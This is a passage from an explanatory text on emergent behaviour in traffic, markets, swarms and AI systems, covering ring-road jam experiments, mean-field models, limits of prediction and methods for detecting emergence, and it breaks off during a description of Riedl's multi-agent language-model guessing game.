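Real cars do not follow the optimal velocity formula exactly. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) points out that the formula makes acceleration grow in proportion to the difference between preferred and actual speed, with no upper limit. The paper's alternative makes acceleration level off, but behaves like the original model when the flow is nearly uniform.

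### The ring road experiment

It was unclear whether human drivers would do the same. Some traffic engineers held that every jam has a bottleneck, such as a merging lane or a slope, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose bottleneck nobody has found. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) used real cars to test whether a jam can form without a bottleneck.

The researchers put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres around, which left about 10.5 metres per car, including the car itself. The cars started nearly evenly spaced, at about 30 km/h. They told the drivers only to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep their speed. A camera at the centre recorded every car.

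Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small differences in the gaps between cars appeared and grew, until several drivers had to stop for a moment. Three minutes into the run, there was a jam of five cars. Cars in the jam stood still while the others drove at about 40 km/h. The jam kept its size and travelled backwards at roughly 20 km/h. Jams on real motorways move at about the same speed, and the researchers matched theirs to an aerial photograph from 1967.

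The model had also predicted roughly how many cars it would take. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, in *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, report that the team had estimated a critical number of about 20 cars. No jam formed with 20 cars, but jams formed with 22 and with 23. In the run with 23, one slow car dissolved the jam, but another soon appeared. (Later experiments used automated cars to remove such jams on purpose.)

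Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) followed up with a larger ring and many more runs in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*. They ran 19 sessions over two days, with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium. On the second day, 25 cars flowed smoothly and 28 or more produced jams, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. In sessions with 28 to 30 cars, both free and jammed flow occurred at the same density. The overloaded server in the previous section could likewise run well or stay stuck under the same load.

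On the first day, however, the drivers were so cautious that their speeds didn't fluctuate more as the density rose, even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left out that day's data, apart from the warm-up sessions. The first day's result weakens their claim that density controls the transition, because the same densities did not have the same effect when people drove more cautiously. It does fit the optimal velocity model, in which the outcome also depends on how quickly drivers adapt and how fast they want to go at a given distance from the car ahead.

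The experiments show that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but not how many motorway jams form this way. The first experiment used a short track and a density chosen to make the flow unstable, and Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the speed was high for such small gaps. They think a bottleneck matters because it raises the density above the critical value. This would partly reconcile the two positions, since most motorway jams could start near bottlenecks and still grow by the mechanism seen on the ring.

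### Densities and averages

A road authority with 100,000 cars on its network can usually work with equations for densities and averages, without knowing where each car is. The retry calculation in the previous section was a model of this kind, because it used requests per second and queue length but did not represent individual programs. Physicists call a model mean-field when each part responds to the average of all the others instead of to particular neighbours.

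For traffic, let ρ be the density in cars per kilometre, v the average speed and q the flow in cars per hour. Then q = ρ·v. Cars don't appear or vanish between junctions, so the density on a stretch of road rises exactly when more cars enter than leave:

∂ρ/∂t = −∂q/∂x

The model also needs a relation between density and speed, which road sensors can supply. One useful result is the speed at which the back of a queue moves. If q₁ and ρ₁ describe the arriving traffic and q₂ and ρ₂ the traffic in the queue, that speed is

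w = (q₂ − q₁)/(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

Suppose 1,800 cars an hour arrive at a density of 20 cars per kilometre, and the queue moves 1,200 cars an hour at a density of 100. Then w, the speed of the back of the queue, is −600/80, or −7.5 km/h. After 20 minutes, the back of the queue is 2.5 kilometres further up the road, so the authority can work out where to put the warning signs without modelling any individual driver's behaviour.

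The simplest models of this kind assume that speed adjusts instantly to density. In the optimal velocity model, this would mean an infinitely large a, and uniform flow would always be stable. These models can describe how a queue grows behind an accident, but they can't produce a jam like the one on the ring. Adding a second equation for the average speed can restore the lag between a change in density and the change in speed.

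The form of that second equation depends on how one averages. *A statistical mechanics approach to macroscopic limits of car-following traffic dynamics* (2021) derives equations for density and average speed from a model in which drivers mostly match the speed of the car ahead and only occasionally adjust towards an optimal speed. The resulting stability condition resembles V′(h) < a/2, but it depends on how sensitively drivers match the speed of the car ahead and almost not at all on a.

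Averaging also hides the differences between parts. The cascade started at 435 kV with the power plant that had the lowest threshold. If all five plants had their average threshold of 437 kV, there would be no cascade at that voltage.

Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, define a measure for this kind of loss. One route is to run the detailed model for a step and then average the result. The other is to average first and then run the simplified model. If D is the detailed step, Ψ the simplified step and π the averaging, the error for a state x is the size of

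π(D(x)) − Ψ(π(x))

and the model's error is the largest such value over all states. If a step covers the whole cascade, the error in the power plant example is at least five disconnected plants. The paper as a whole is a research proposal with only a small pilot, but this measure is useful without the rest of it. It also explains why an averaged model may perform well for years, since the error may be small in every state that the system has visited so far.

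### Diagrams of who influences whom

When nobody has the numbers for any of these models, for instance because the system is still being planned, engineers can still draw which parts influence which others and look for feedback loops. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov developed a notation for this, called Agentology, at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin (*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025).

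Agentology has two types of diagram. One, the structure diagram, shows the agents and their connections. Its symbols distinguish software that always gives the same output for the same input, software whose output is partly random, and people. Different lines show whether one agent passes information or a task to another, two agents communicate, or they coordinate through something in their surroundings, as drivers do through a traffic light.

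A process diagram shows what happens over time, with the micro level at the bottom and the macro level at the top. Solid arrows show the order of events and dashed arrows show feedback, which may be reinforcing or inhibiting. For a traffic jam, the braking cars would be at the bottom and the queue at the top, with an arrow leading up from the cars to the queue and a dashed arrow leading back down. Darius and colleagues stress that such a loop is necessary for emergence but does not guarantee it.

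The notation is meant to help people recognise the same structure in different systems. One recurring risk pattern is "collective quality deterioration", in which AI systems supply one another with training data and all get worse. For example, a language model produces false statements, which end up on the web. A program then collects web pages without checking them, and the next model learns from these pages. In a second diagram, people correct the false statements before the next round of training. Darius and colleagues class the version without correction as Fromm's unstable type IIb and the version with correction as his stable type IIa.

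But a diagram can't show whether the correction is large enough. Suppose each round of training turns 100 false pages into 110. If editors remove 20 of them, 90 are left and the problem shrinks. If they remove only 5, 105 are left and it grows. The diagram is the same in both cases.

Darius and colleagues describe other patterns, such as the echo chamber, a group of agents that confirm one another's information and work against other groups. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* also lists the concentration of power, strong coupling between agents and the allocation of shared resources. The patterns come from earlier literature and two invented scenarios, about a smart power grid and a welfare system, so they are more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence of how often such failures occur.

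### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Any model with numerical parameters needs to be calibrated, by choosing values that make its output match data, and then validated, by comparing its output with data not used in calibration. A model can match both sets of data and still be wrong about why the system behaves as it does.

Even the numbers in a model may change between runs. Nakayama and colleagues estimated the curve of preferred speeds from their recordings and got a different maximum speed for the run with 22 cars than for the run with 23. They suggest that the drivers may have adapted to the situation or improved with practice. A curve estimated from one run would therefore have been slightly wrong for the other, even though both runs used the same track.

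A harder problem is that different rules for the parts can produce the same pattern in the whole. In the optimal velocity model, drivers see the gap at once but take time to change speed. Orosz, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Exciting traffic jams*, instead give drivers a reaction time, so that they respond to a situation that has already passed. Both models produce jams. Measuring the delay between one car's movement and the next car's wouldn't easily show which rule drivers follow either. In a separate paper, Bando, Hasebe and colleagues showed that the optimal velocity model produces delays of about one second, close to those in real traffic, although its formula contains no delay.

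The consequences for control become clear when drivers look two cars ahead. In *Generalized Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow*, they give a weight p to the gap in front of the next car and the rest of the weight to their own gap. Uniform flow is then unstable when

V′(h) > (a/2)·(1 + 2p)

Two hypothetical groups of drivers have the same curve V. The first group has a = 1.5 and looks only at the car directly ahead, so p = 0. The second group adapts more slowly, with a = 1, but looks further ahead, with p = 0.25. The limit is 0.75 for both. With the tanh curve from before, both groups produce jams at gaps within about 0.55 of h = 2 and at no others, so a road authority that knows only the densities at which jams form can't tell the two groups apart.

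If fog then hides everything beyond the next car, nothing changes for the first group, but for the second group p drops to zero and the limit falls to 0.5. Jams now form in the second group at any gap within about 0.88 of h = 2. At a gap of 2.7, both groups would drive smoothly on a clear day, but only the first would in fog. An authority that had calibrated the first group's model when its drivers behaved like the second group would see no need to lower the speed limit.

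Working backwards from a desired pattern has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that there may be no set of rules that produces a given target, or there may be several. Data on individual parts can narrow the choice. For example, the optimal velocity model predicts that cars braking into a jam drive faster than the preferred speed for their gap and that cars leaving it drive slower, which recordings of single cars can confirm or refute. A more decisive test is to change a condition for which the candidate models predict different effects, as the fog does here, and see which prediction comes true.

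## How far emergent effects can be predicted

Even with the right model, an engineer may be unable to predict what a system will do. There may be too many combinations to check, small measurement errors may grow, the calculation may take too long, or the parts may change in the meantime. These obstacles need different remedies, because better sensors don't speed up a calculation and a faster computer doesn't help if the parts change after the forecast.

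### Too many combinations

Twenty parts form 190 pairs, which a team of engineers could examine one by one. They also form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, because each part can be in or out of a group (2²⁰ combinations, minus the empty group and the 20 single parts). Each extra part roughly doubles the number of groups, which is why Adler and colleagues think nobody can monitor every interaction.

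The order of events adds more cases. In *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) consider a toy market in which each trader works through a fixed list of purchases and sales, so only the relative timing of different traders' actions can vary. With n traders and s actions each, there are (n·s)!/(s!)ⁿ possible sequences. Three traders with four actions each can produce 34,650 sequences, and four traders with five actions each can produce 11.7 billion.

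Prediction is still possible when there are too many cases to check individually. In the optimal velocity model, each driver responds only to the car ahead, so a few lines of algebra cover a ring of any length.

### Small differences that grow

In a stable system, a rough measurement is good enough. In an unstable one, small differences grow. If an error doubles every minute, an error of one part in a million is as large as the quantity itself after 20 minutes. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten minutes. In general, if errors grow at a rate λ, the initial error is δ and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast is useful for a time of

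ln(Δ/δ)/λ

Accuracy appears only inside the logarithm, so better sensors bring little.

The overall behaviour of a system can be easier to predict than the behaviour of its parts. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the room is still easy to predict. Researchers could likewise estimate how many cars would cause a jam on the ring road, but their estimate did not identify which driver would have to stop first.

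### Answers that only simulation can give

A system may be fully known and free of measurement error, and still leave no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. The philosopher Mark Bedau built a definition of emergence on this idea, which he defends in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules of the parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", in the wording that Baker quotes in *Emergence and Simulation*. (Fromm's "weak" type is something else, since it depends on the kind of feedback.)

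The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore calculate where a glider on an otherwise empty grid will be after four million steps without simulating them, so its position is not weakly emergent. For many other patterns, no shortcut is known that would replace simulating each step.

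That leaves open whether a shortcut exists. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, gives a partial answer. *Analysis Problems for Sequential Dynamical Systems and Communicating State Machines* (Barrett, Hunt and colleagues, 2001) studies networks that are about as simple as possible. Each node stores one bit, and the nodes update one after another in a fixed order. A node's new value depends only on how many 1s there are among its own bit and its neighbours' bits. The reachability problem is whether a network that starts in one given state will ever reach another.

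Barrett and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if all nodes use the same rule and have the same number of neighbours. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Barrett and colleagues therefore conclude only that no method of prediction is "likely to be more efficient than running the simulation itself".

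The result covers only exact questions about known networks whose rules never change. It shows that some of these networks are hard to predict, not that a typical one is. It also concerns the long run. One can check whether a network reaches the target within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. Long-run prediction is harder because a network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ states and may pass through a vast number of them before it repeats itself.

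The difficulty of prediction also depends on the rules the nodes follow. Barrett and colleagues show that deciding whether a network will reach a given state takes only polynomial time if each node switches to 1 when at least a certain number of the bits it sees are 1, and to 0 otherwise. This resembles a crude model of a cascade, in which a part fails once enough of its neighbours have failed. Such networks soon settle into a state that no longer changes, so one can find the answer by running them until they stop. The hard cases require rules under which more 1s can also switch a node off, as when drivers avoid a road because others are using it.

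*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists classical results that show a similar contrast for a broader class of systems. Reachability is PSPACE-complete if the system's memory is limited, but solvable in polynomial time if its time is limited.

### Any number of parts

The maker of a robot swarm may want a guarantee that holds for any number of robots. If each robot has finitely many internal states, a computer can in principle check any one swarm size by exhaustive search, but it can't check every size this way. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, as *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) recounts, so no program can give the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has.

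Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a short proof, which turns the parts into a computer.

1. Take any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
2. Write a small program with which one part imitates one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state.
3. Number the parts, so that each can exchange messages with its left and right neighbours.
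4. If the machine eventually accepts its input, it has used some finite number N of cells, so a system of N parts reaches the accepting state. If the machine never accepts, no system of any size reaches that state.

A general method for checking such systems would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine accepts its input, which is known to be impossible.

The proof relies on the numbering. Esparza also considers identical parts without numbers, which he calls an anonymous crowd. This case is realistic because cars that exchange traffic information might need to stay anonymous to avoid being tracked. For such a crowd, an algorithm can decide whether any part can reach an unsafe state, though it may need an absurd amount of computation.

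Some other designs have a cutoff, a small system size at which a successful check proves the property for all sizes. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues) reports cutoffs of 2 to 5 parts for rings whose parts only pass round a token that carries no value. If the token can carry a value, the problem becomes undecidable again.

| System | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
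| A fixed number of one-bit nodes, all with the same counting rule | Does it ever reach a given state? | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed number of one-bit nodes with simple threshold rules | Does it ever reach a given state? | polynomial time |
| Any number of numbered parts | Can a part reach a given state at some system size? | undecidable |
| Any number of anonymous parts that broadcast to all | Can a part reach an unsafe state? | decidable, but the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |
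| Any number of anonymous parts that share a memory with a lock | Can a part reach an unsafe state? | decidable, with memory that may grow exponentially |
| A ring of any size with a contentless token | Does a property from certain classes hold? | a check of rings with up to 2 to 5 parts is enough |

A designer can make a system easier to verify by restricting how its parts communicate. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure that always decides whether a swarm that fits their model has a given emergent property. They apply it to an algorithm that keeps robots together in a group. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano assume that the robots also act at random. The problem is then undecidable for the properties they consider, and they offer only a partial procedure.

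In financial markets, formal verification is at an earlier stage. Inverso and colleagues model no market and verify no property themselves. Their paper is a research programme, and its main contribution is to separate four classes of market property:

- Core properties follow from the rules of the exchange. For example, after the exchange has processed all orders, the highest offer to buy must be below the lowest offer to sell.
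- Strategic properties depend on how traders exploit the rules, for instance by trading against an outdated offer before its owner can change it.
- Market-quality properties, such as stability, depend on both the rules and the traders.
- Empirical regularities are patterns in market data, such as the fact that large price movements are more common than one would expect.

Only the core properties are natural candidates for proof, and most of the emergent effects that would worry a regulator are not among them. Inverso and colleagues suggest checking small markets exhaustively and simulating larger ones. They also report that exhaustive methods soon reach their limits, and can become infeasible after a few rounds of moves when applied to simplified ant colonies.

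### Parts that change

The results so far assume that the rules stay the same, but in practice owners update their software, people learn, and newcomers join. Waymo's confirmation requests stopped working once its fleet had grown. A forecast based on the first few months after German petrol stations adopted pricing software would have missed the rise in margins.

People may also respond to the forecast itself. Suppose an accident would delay drivers by 30 minutes if nobody knew about it, and each minute of announced delay diverts enough drivers to shorten the real delay by half a minute. If the road authority announces 30 minutes, the delay is 15. If d is the announced delay, the forecast comes true only when

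d = 30 − d/2

which gives 20 minutes. The authority can make a correct forecast, but it needs to know how drivers respond to announcements as well as how traffic flows. That response may change if the forecasts turn out to be unreliable.

### Coarse descriptions that stay predictable

An engineer may be able to predict what matters about a whole system without predicting every part. The speed of the back of a queue could be calculated from four numbers, without information about individual drivers. Markets have similar regularities. Inverso and colleagues note that past returns are little help in predicting the direction of the next price movement, yet the average effect of a large order on the price is roughly proportional to the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far on average.

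Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea systematically in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They used rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which researchers refer to by number. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had suggested that many complex rules are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find the state after a million steps is to calculate every step.

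To simplify a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld group neighbouring cells into blocks and replace each block with a single value. They then look for a new rule for the blocks that gives the same result whether they make this replacement before or after the run, so that the error measure from the previous section is exactly zero.

Rule 146 is one example. A cell becomes 1 if the three cells it depends on are 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting pattern looks random. If we group the cells in threes and give a block the value 1 only when all three of its cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This works because under rule 146 a run of three 1s can only come from a run of five. Long runs of 1s therefore lose a cell at each end in every step, and a run of 300 disappears after about 150 steps. We can predict this without a simulation,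 but the pattern around the run remains as complicated as before.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether their computers were too slow to find one. The result is weaker evidence than the number suggests that irreducible systems can be predictable on a larger scale. Rule 146 may not be irreducible. The only rule they knew to be irreducible was rule 110, and the predictable description they found for it is trivial: the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting state.

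A system that nobody can predict in detail may still have a useful coarse description, but no theorem guarantees one. An engineer has to find it, and it may not answer the question that matters. For example, a description of rule 146 in terms of long runs doesn't help someone who needs the value of a particular cell.

### What test runs can establish

If neither algebra nor a coarse description is available, engineers can simulate the system many times and count how often something happens. Statistical model checking does this with a guarantee on the error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of independent runs that are enough to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most α of being further off:

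n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

Keeping the error within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence requires ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error requires four times as many. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of parts, so 18,445 are enough for ten parts or ten million, although each run takes longer with more parts.

*Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated economy of 20 agents, who either work with technologies they know or lose output while searching for better ones. The software added runs in batches of 30 until it could estimate the logarithm of total output with a 95 percent confidence interval no wider than 1. When the researchers varied how much workers gain from sharing a technology, 30 to 60 runs were enough. This is far below 18,445, partly because the software uses the variation it observes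 instead of assuming the worst case, and partly because the target was loose, since an interval of width 1 covers a factor of about 2.7 in output.

The method stopped working when agents could carry more of their skills over to a new technology. The results then varied so much from run to run that the software did not reach the target. Blando and colleagues point out that early luck can put this economy on very different paths.

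Rare failures need a different calculation, because an estimate to within 0.01 is useless for an event with a probability of one in a million. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 18,445 runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that p is below about one in 6,100.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers out of reach for current AI components. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would take 34 years, during which nobody could change the software. A safety case therefore needs evidence besides test hours.

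Both calculations assume independent runs under the conditions the system will meet in use. A thousand driverless cars in one power cut provide a single test of the remote staff, because they all wait for the same people. If a simulation leaves out the power cut, running it 18,445 times gives a precise estimate only of how often the system fails in normal conditions.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

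Even if nobody can calculate where a tipping point lies, a system may behave differently as it approaches one. In many models, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Let x be the distance from the normal state, and let b be the fraction of a disturbance that is left after one step:

x(t+1) = b·x(t) + noise

If the noise has variance s², then x has variance s²/(1 − b²), and the correlation between one value of x and the next, called the autocorrelation, is b. Recovery slows as b approaches 1. When b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times s². An observer can measure the variance and autocorrelation without knowing the system's equations. Marten Scheffer and colleagues made these signals widely known in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), a review that covers ecosystems, the climate, epileptic seizures and financial markets.

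At 800 new requests a second, the server from the retry example needed four seconds to clear the backlog from a one-second pause. At 950, it would have only 50 requests a second to spare instead of 200, so the same pause would take 19 seconds to clear. An operator who records recovery times would notice the spare capacity shrinking.

The same server can also fail without this warning. At a steady 800 requests a second, its recovery times stay the same until the five-second pause leaves it stuck. The pause is long enough to push the server across the boundary even though it had not been moving closer to it. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (2010) that models with complicated dynamics, such as chaos, can also change abruptly without the usual signals.

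Autocorrelation can also fall as a system approaches its stability limit. For n controllers that each correct a fraction k of the same gap, b equals 1 − n·k. As n·k approaches its limit of 2, b approaches −1. The variance rises, but the autocorrelation falls because each overshoot follows one in the opposite direction. An alarm set to respond to rising autocorrelation would therefore not go off.

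False alarms are harder to count, because researchers usually study systems known to have collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. The usual statistics gave warnings in these runs more often than they should have. A signal found in records of past collapses may therefore come partly from how researchers chose the records.

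In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues tested whether five US and European share indices recovered more slowly from shocks before major crashes. They found no such slowing, but the variance did rise. They attribute this to stronger shocks in a market that stayed far from any tipping point. Rising variance could still serve as a warning, but they caution that it may also produce false alarms.

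## Detecting emergent behaviour while a system runs

Average speed did not reveal the jams in the simulated ring of 100 cars. To raise an alarm, an observer needs a measure that changes when a pattern forms, and a threshold that the measure is unlikely to cross by chance. The methods in this section are for detecting patterns that are already forming, whereas early warning signals are meant to anticipate them.

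### Order as a drop in entropy

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, define emergence as the formation of order from disorder through self-organisation. People often recognise this at a glance, and the two researchers wanted a machine to do the same. Their measure uses entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, sets out the calculation:

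1. Choose an attribute A that has a finite list of possible values, such as the zone a car is in.
2. Observe the value for every part.
3. Calculate the share pⱼ of parts that have each value j, and treat it as a probability.
4. Compute the entropy, H_A = Σ pⱼ·log₂(1/pⱼ).

Entropy is highest when all values are equally common and zero when every part has the same value. Emergence is the drop in entropy from the start of the process to its end:

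H_start − H_end

To judge a single moment, the observer compares the current entropy with its maximum:

E_A = H_A,max − H_A

Dividing E_A by the maximum gives a number between 0 and 1, which makes systems of different sizes easier to compare. Only the ranking matters, so 0.4 means more order than 0.2 but not twice as much.

For example, take 60 cars on a road with four zones in a row. If the cars spread evenly, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which zone a randomly chosen car is in, and the entropy is 2 bits. If 45 cars are in the first zone and 5 in each of the others, the entropy is

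0.75·log₂(1/0.75) + 3·(1/12)·log₂ 12 ≈ 1.21 bits

| Cars in zones 1 to 4 | Entropy in bits | Drop from the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 45, 5, 5, 5 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| 30, 30, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30, 0, 30, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The alarm limit has to allow for chance, because 60 cars that each picked a zone at random would rarely split into four groups of exactly 15. Their entropy would fall more than 0.14 bits below the maximum about 1 percent of the time. If the limit were set there, an observer that took one reading a minute would raise a false alarm about once every 100 minutes. The drop of 0.79 bits is far larger than chance would produce.

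### Patterns that entropy misses

The third and fourth rows of the table have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the shares, not on which zone has which share. But the two rows may describe different situations. In the third, a single queue could stretch across the border between two neighbouring zones. In the fourth, there are two separate groups of cars with an empty zone between them.

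The choice of attribute matters even more. Richter illustrates this with nine balls in a neat formation, five green and four red. Their positions look orderly, but the entropy of their colours is 0.99 bits, almost the maximum of 1.

On the ring road, the choice of attribute can reverse the result. The entropy of speed is zero in uniform flow, but about 1 bit once half the cars are in jams and half are driving fast. An observer measuring speed would conclude that order had decreased, while one measuring position could conclude that it had increased. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen argue more generally that a system can appear to organise or disorganise itself, depending on the level of description.

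An observer can track several attributes at once, and Richter calls the resulting list of values a fingerprint of the system. The fingerprint still misses patterns in how attributes combine. Suppose half the cars are slow and half are in the left lane. Neither number changes if all the slow cars move to the left lane and all the fast ones to the right. The observer could count combinations of values instead, but ten attributes with four values each have more than a million combinations, and 60 cars can have at most 60 of them at once.

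The measure also doesn't show what caused the order. Mnif and Müller-Schloer's definition requires the order to arise by self-organisation, but entropy drops by the same amount whether 45 cars gather in one zone on their own or a police officer directs them there.

### Comparing whole distributions

If a queue of 45 cars dissolves in zone 1 and another forms in zone 2, the entropy is 1.21 bits both before and after. A divergence measure would detect the move because it compares two distributions value by value. Dominik Fisch and colleagues proposed such measures for technical systems in 2010, as a refinement of Mnif and Müller-Schloer's approach.

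One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the current distribution and q an earlier one, it is

D(p, q) = Σ pⱼ·log₂(pⱼ/qⱼ)

For the queue that moved from zone 1 to zone 2, this gives about 2.11 bits. If q is the even distribution, D equals the drop from the maximum entropy, so Richter's E_A is the special case of D in which the observer always compares the system with complete disorder.

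The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when a car enters a zone that was empty in the earlier distribution. The Hellinger distance avoids this problem:

√(1 − Σ √(pⱼ·qⱼ))

It always lies between 0 and 1, and is about 0.58 for the queue that moved.

A divergence shows that something has changed, but not whether the change created order. Morning rush-hour traffic would produce a large divergence every day if the observer compared it with night-time traffic. The observer therefore needs a suitable reference for normal behaviour, which is hard to find in a system that keeps changing.

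### Detection by the parts themselves

All these measures assume that someone can collect data from every part. In a system of systems, the owners may refuse to share their data, or there may be too much of it to send to one place. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) gives the example of counting congested streets to detect when congestion forms or dissolves. Nobody in a fully distributed system can see every street, but each driver notices when traffic slows down.

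An algorithm called DETect uses this feedback from the whole to its parts. O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe how each part runs it:

1. The part uses statistical methods to select which of its own properties and which properties of its surroundings to monitor.
2. It tracks the relationship between them. On an empty road, for example, a car's speed may have little to do with the distance to the car ahead, but in a queue the two are closely linked.
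3. If the relationship changes significantly, the part checks with others whether enough of them have experienced a similar change at the same time.
4. If they agree, the algorithm reports that emergence has occurred.

A group of unreliable detectors is much more reliable when its members agree. Suppose each of 20 cars has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any given minute. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least ten cars raise one in the same minute is about one in 88 million. But a sudden shower may slow all 20 cars at once, and they would then agree on an effect caused by the weather rather than by their interaction.

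An earlier thesis with the same title, by O'Toole (2016), tested DETect in simulations of flocking, pedestrians walking in opposite directions, and road traffic. The parts detected when a pattern formed in all three simulations, but detected when it ended only in the pedestrian and traffic simulations. Detecting the end matters when a controller has to stop intervening at the right time.

DETect removes the central observer and much of the need to choose attributes in advance, but it requires individual parts to notice the effect and report it honestly. Drivers usually want a jam to end, but sellers whose pricing programs have settled on high prices benefit from the effect and have little reason to report it.

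### Information that only the group has

Besides order, a possible sign of emergence is that the parts together carry information that none of them carries alone. The basic quantity is mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

Suppose a lamp is on exactly when one of two switches is up and the other is down, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. One switch alone reveals nothing about the lamp, while both together reveal everything, which is 1 bit. This information is synergistic. Information is redundant if either source provides it, like two thermometers in the same room, and unique if only one source does. For two sources X₁ and X₂, the total is

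I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Researchers can calculate the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both together using data. This gives three equations with four unknowns, so they have to define one of the unknowns separately. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). For the lamp, both are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

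Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This test is very different from measuring entropy. Cars that always match each other's speed are perfectly ordered, but each car's speed reveals all the others' speeds, so their information is redundant rather than synergistic.

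One difficulty with the method is that redundancy has several competing definitions, and some of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict one another. The number of terms also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7.8 million with six, so Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more sources. In practice, researchers examine pairs or triplets, or compute a single summary number. They must also decide what counts as a part, which outcome matters and how far ahead to look, much as users of entropy must choose an attribute.

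### Riedl's experiments with language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied information decomposition to groups of ten AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how large their group is. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

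The game is hard for agents that all react in the same way. If the target is 500 and ten agents each guess 40, the sum is 400. If all ten then add 20, the sum is 600, and if all ten then subtract 20, the sum returns to 400. Controllers that all correct the same gap overshoot in the same way. If only five agents add 20, the group hits the target, so the agents need to behave differently from one another.

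Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's tests compares the group with the sum of its members. Let V be the group's error, which is its sum minus the target, and let Xₖ be the amount by which agent k's guess differs from an equal share of the target. The score is

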